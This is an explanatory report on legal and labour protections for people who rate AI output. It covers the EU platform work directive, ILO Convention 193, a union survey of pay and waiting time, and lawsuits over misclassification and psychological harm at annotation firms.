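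Platforms also may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, published on the Hungarian news site 444. This rule targets automated surveillance by the platform, so it probably doesn't stop a researcher from asking consenting raters how distressed they feel after reading violent replies.

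The directive bars platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on platform workers or endanger their mental health, according to a summary by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency. The directive uses "platform workers" only for people with an employment relationship, so a self-employed rater facing a countdown timer couldn't rely on this safeguard.

AI companies often buy ratings through several layers of contractors. When a platform uses intermediaries, the European Union requires that people who contract with an intermediary get the same level of protection as those who contract directly with the platform.

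### Four countries met the deadline

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't published a draft.

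Unions also worry about what the late laws will contain, and warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

People generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until their country has turned it into national law, so a rater in Tallinn can rely on the new rules but one in Berlin mostly can't. The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million for its delay with a directive on whistleblowers. A fine puts pressure on the government but doesn't compensate the workers who went without protection. The directive doesn't protect British raters, because the UK has left the EU.

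### What the International Labour Conference adopted

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, sets labour standards through an annual conference of governments, employers and unions. On June 12, 2026, the conference adopted Convention 193, the first global treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8. The United States voted against it. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports 36 abstentions, while MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu's *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, an article from a law firm that represents employers, reports 38.

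The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) covers online raters. It applies to paid work that a digital platform organises or facilitates, online or in person, whatever the worker's employment status. Human Rights Watch gives data labelling and content moderation as examples of such work. Governments may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where there are substantial special problems, provided they consult employers and unions and explain their reasons. Research platforms could ask for such an exclusion.

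The treaty requires governments to ensure a minimum wage only for platform workers in an employment relationship. For other platform workers, governments have to "give consideration" to whether the same protection should apply, so a country could consider the matter, decide against it and still comply. MacDonald and colleagues describe the treaty more broadly, as calling on governments to ensure that platform workers receive a minimum wage.

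Self-employed raters would gain more from the other provisions:

- Platforms must pay the money they owe in full and on time.
- Before people start work, platforms must tell them about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them.
- People can ask for a written explanation when an automated decision seriously harms their access to work.
- They can ask for a review when such a decision withholds their pay or closes their account, and the platform must have "appropriate human involvement".
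- They can leave work that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger, without undue consequences.

The right to a review would address one of raters' main complaints, but perhaps less often than it seems, because the treaty provides it only for decisions generated by an automated system. If a researcher personally rejects honest work for a bad reason, the rater would have to rely on the treaty's more general provision for fair dispute resolution. The right to leave dangerous work would also seldom apply to rating tasks, since distressing text rarely poses an imminent danger.

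Like other ILO conventions, this one binds only countries that ratify it. It comes into force 12 months after the second ratification, so it could not take effect anywhere before June 2027. MacDonald and colleagues think the United States is unlikely to ratify it but expect dozens of other countries to. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work in the platform* describes the convention as policy guidance until then.

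### Pay and conditions at contract annotation firms

Courts are most likely to settle these questions in cases involving contract annotation firms. Raters at these firms may do the same work for months, follow detailed instructions and depend on one firm for most of their income, which makes them look more like employees than people who take occasional studies on Prolific do.

Advertised pay varies widely. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) also describes a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour on a data project as another contractor earned in a week. But $400 is the top of an advertised range, and a listing doesn't guarantee any hours.

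The best figures on general work in the United States come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report from the Communications Workers of America. The union's branch for workers at Google's parent company wrote it with TechEquity, an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. Most of these workers work for contractors that supply large technology companies.

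The median worker reported $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

Unpaid waiting lowers the real hourly rate. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight makes $11.76 an hour. That is well above the federal minimum wage but below California's, which was $16.50 in 2025. For many of these workers, a successful misclassification claim would therefore be worth more under state law than under federal law.

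The survey also found problems that affect the quality of ratings. About 87% of respondents said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Of those given a set time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The report also covers unpaid training and sudden loss of access to work.

These percentages come from a small sample of 160 people and don't describe all American data workers. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to respond. Respondents also estimated their waiting time from memory. The finding that many workers wait without pay is still credible because it matches what browser plugins recorded on MTurk.

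Large American employers generally have to give employees 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but the law doesn't count contractors. An annotation firm can therefore end a project with thousands of contractors overnight if its contracts allow it.

### Lawsuits over status and psychological harm

In *Otey v. CrowdFlower*, filed in 2012, workers claimed that a company that split clients' data jobs into tiny online tasks owed them the federal minimum wage. The company settled for about $585,000, so the court never decided whether the workers were employees.

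More recent cases make similar claims about AI work. In December 2024, a former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, sued the company in California, alleging that it had misclassified its workers as contractors and underpaid them. Another worker filed a similar suit a few weeks later. In May 2025, Surge AI, which recruits raters through the site DataAnnotation, faced a California lawsuit alleging misclassification. These are allegations, but the legal theory is serious in California, where the companies would have to prove that rating AI output is outside their usual business.

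The US Department of Labor also investigated whether Scale AI complied with federal wage law and ended its inquiry in May 2025. Ending an investigation isn't a ruling that the workers were contractors, and it doesn't prevent them from suing under state law.

In a separate lawsuit, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, filed in a federal court in California in January 2025, workers alleged that they were traumatised by having to write and judge material about subjects such as suicide and child abuse without adequate safeguards. Scale AI said that it complied with the law and would defend itself vigorously. It said that it warned people about sensitive content, let them opt out at any time and offered wellness programmes. It also denied taking on projects that involve child sexual abuse material.

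That reply raises the factual question of whether people could opt out without losing income. The question also matters for ordinary rating studies, because a right to skip upsetting tasks is of little use to someone who has no other tasks available.

American employees who get hurt at work can usually claim workers' compensation without proving that anyone was at fault, but in exchange they generally can't sue their employer for negligence. Contractors can sue, but they have to prove that the company breached a duty to them and that the work caused their condition. Causation is hard to prove for someone who rated disturbing material for several firms.

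The closest precedent is another settlement, from 2020, in which Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American content moderators who had worked for its contractors and said the job had damaged their mental health. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing. The case shows that a client can end up paying for harm to people it never employed, which gives AI companies a financial reason to ask how their suppliers treat raters.

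### Voluntary pressure

Outside the courts, raters can try to bargain collectively, but their status as independent contractors is an obstacle here too. American law protects employees' right to form a union and bargain, but excludes independent contractors. Competition law may treat self-employed people who agree on a minimum price as a cartel. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that let self-employed people who work alone bargain collectively with platforms in many cases. The Communications Workers of America, a union, wants companies to stop using non-disclosure agreements in ways that make workers afraid to speak about their conditions.

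Fairwork publicly scores platforms out of ten, with up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It awards a point only if it finds enough evidence that the platform meets the standard, so a low score can mean bad conditions or a platform that didn't supply evidence. Its pay standard applies whatever the type of contract, so it covers the self-employed raters whom minimum-wage law leaves out.

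A platform can change its policies, send Fairwork better evidence or ignore the score. Raters who need the money can rarely afford to boycott a badly rated platform, so the pressure has to come mostly from customers. A university or AI company could refuse to buy ratings from a supplier that doesn't pay raters for waiting and training time, and could make that pay a legally enforceable condition of the contract.
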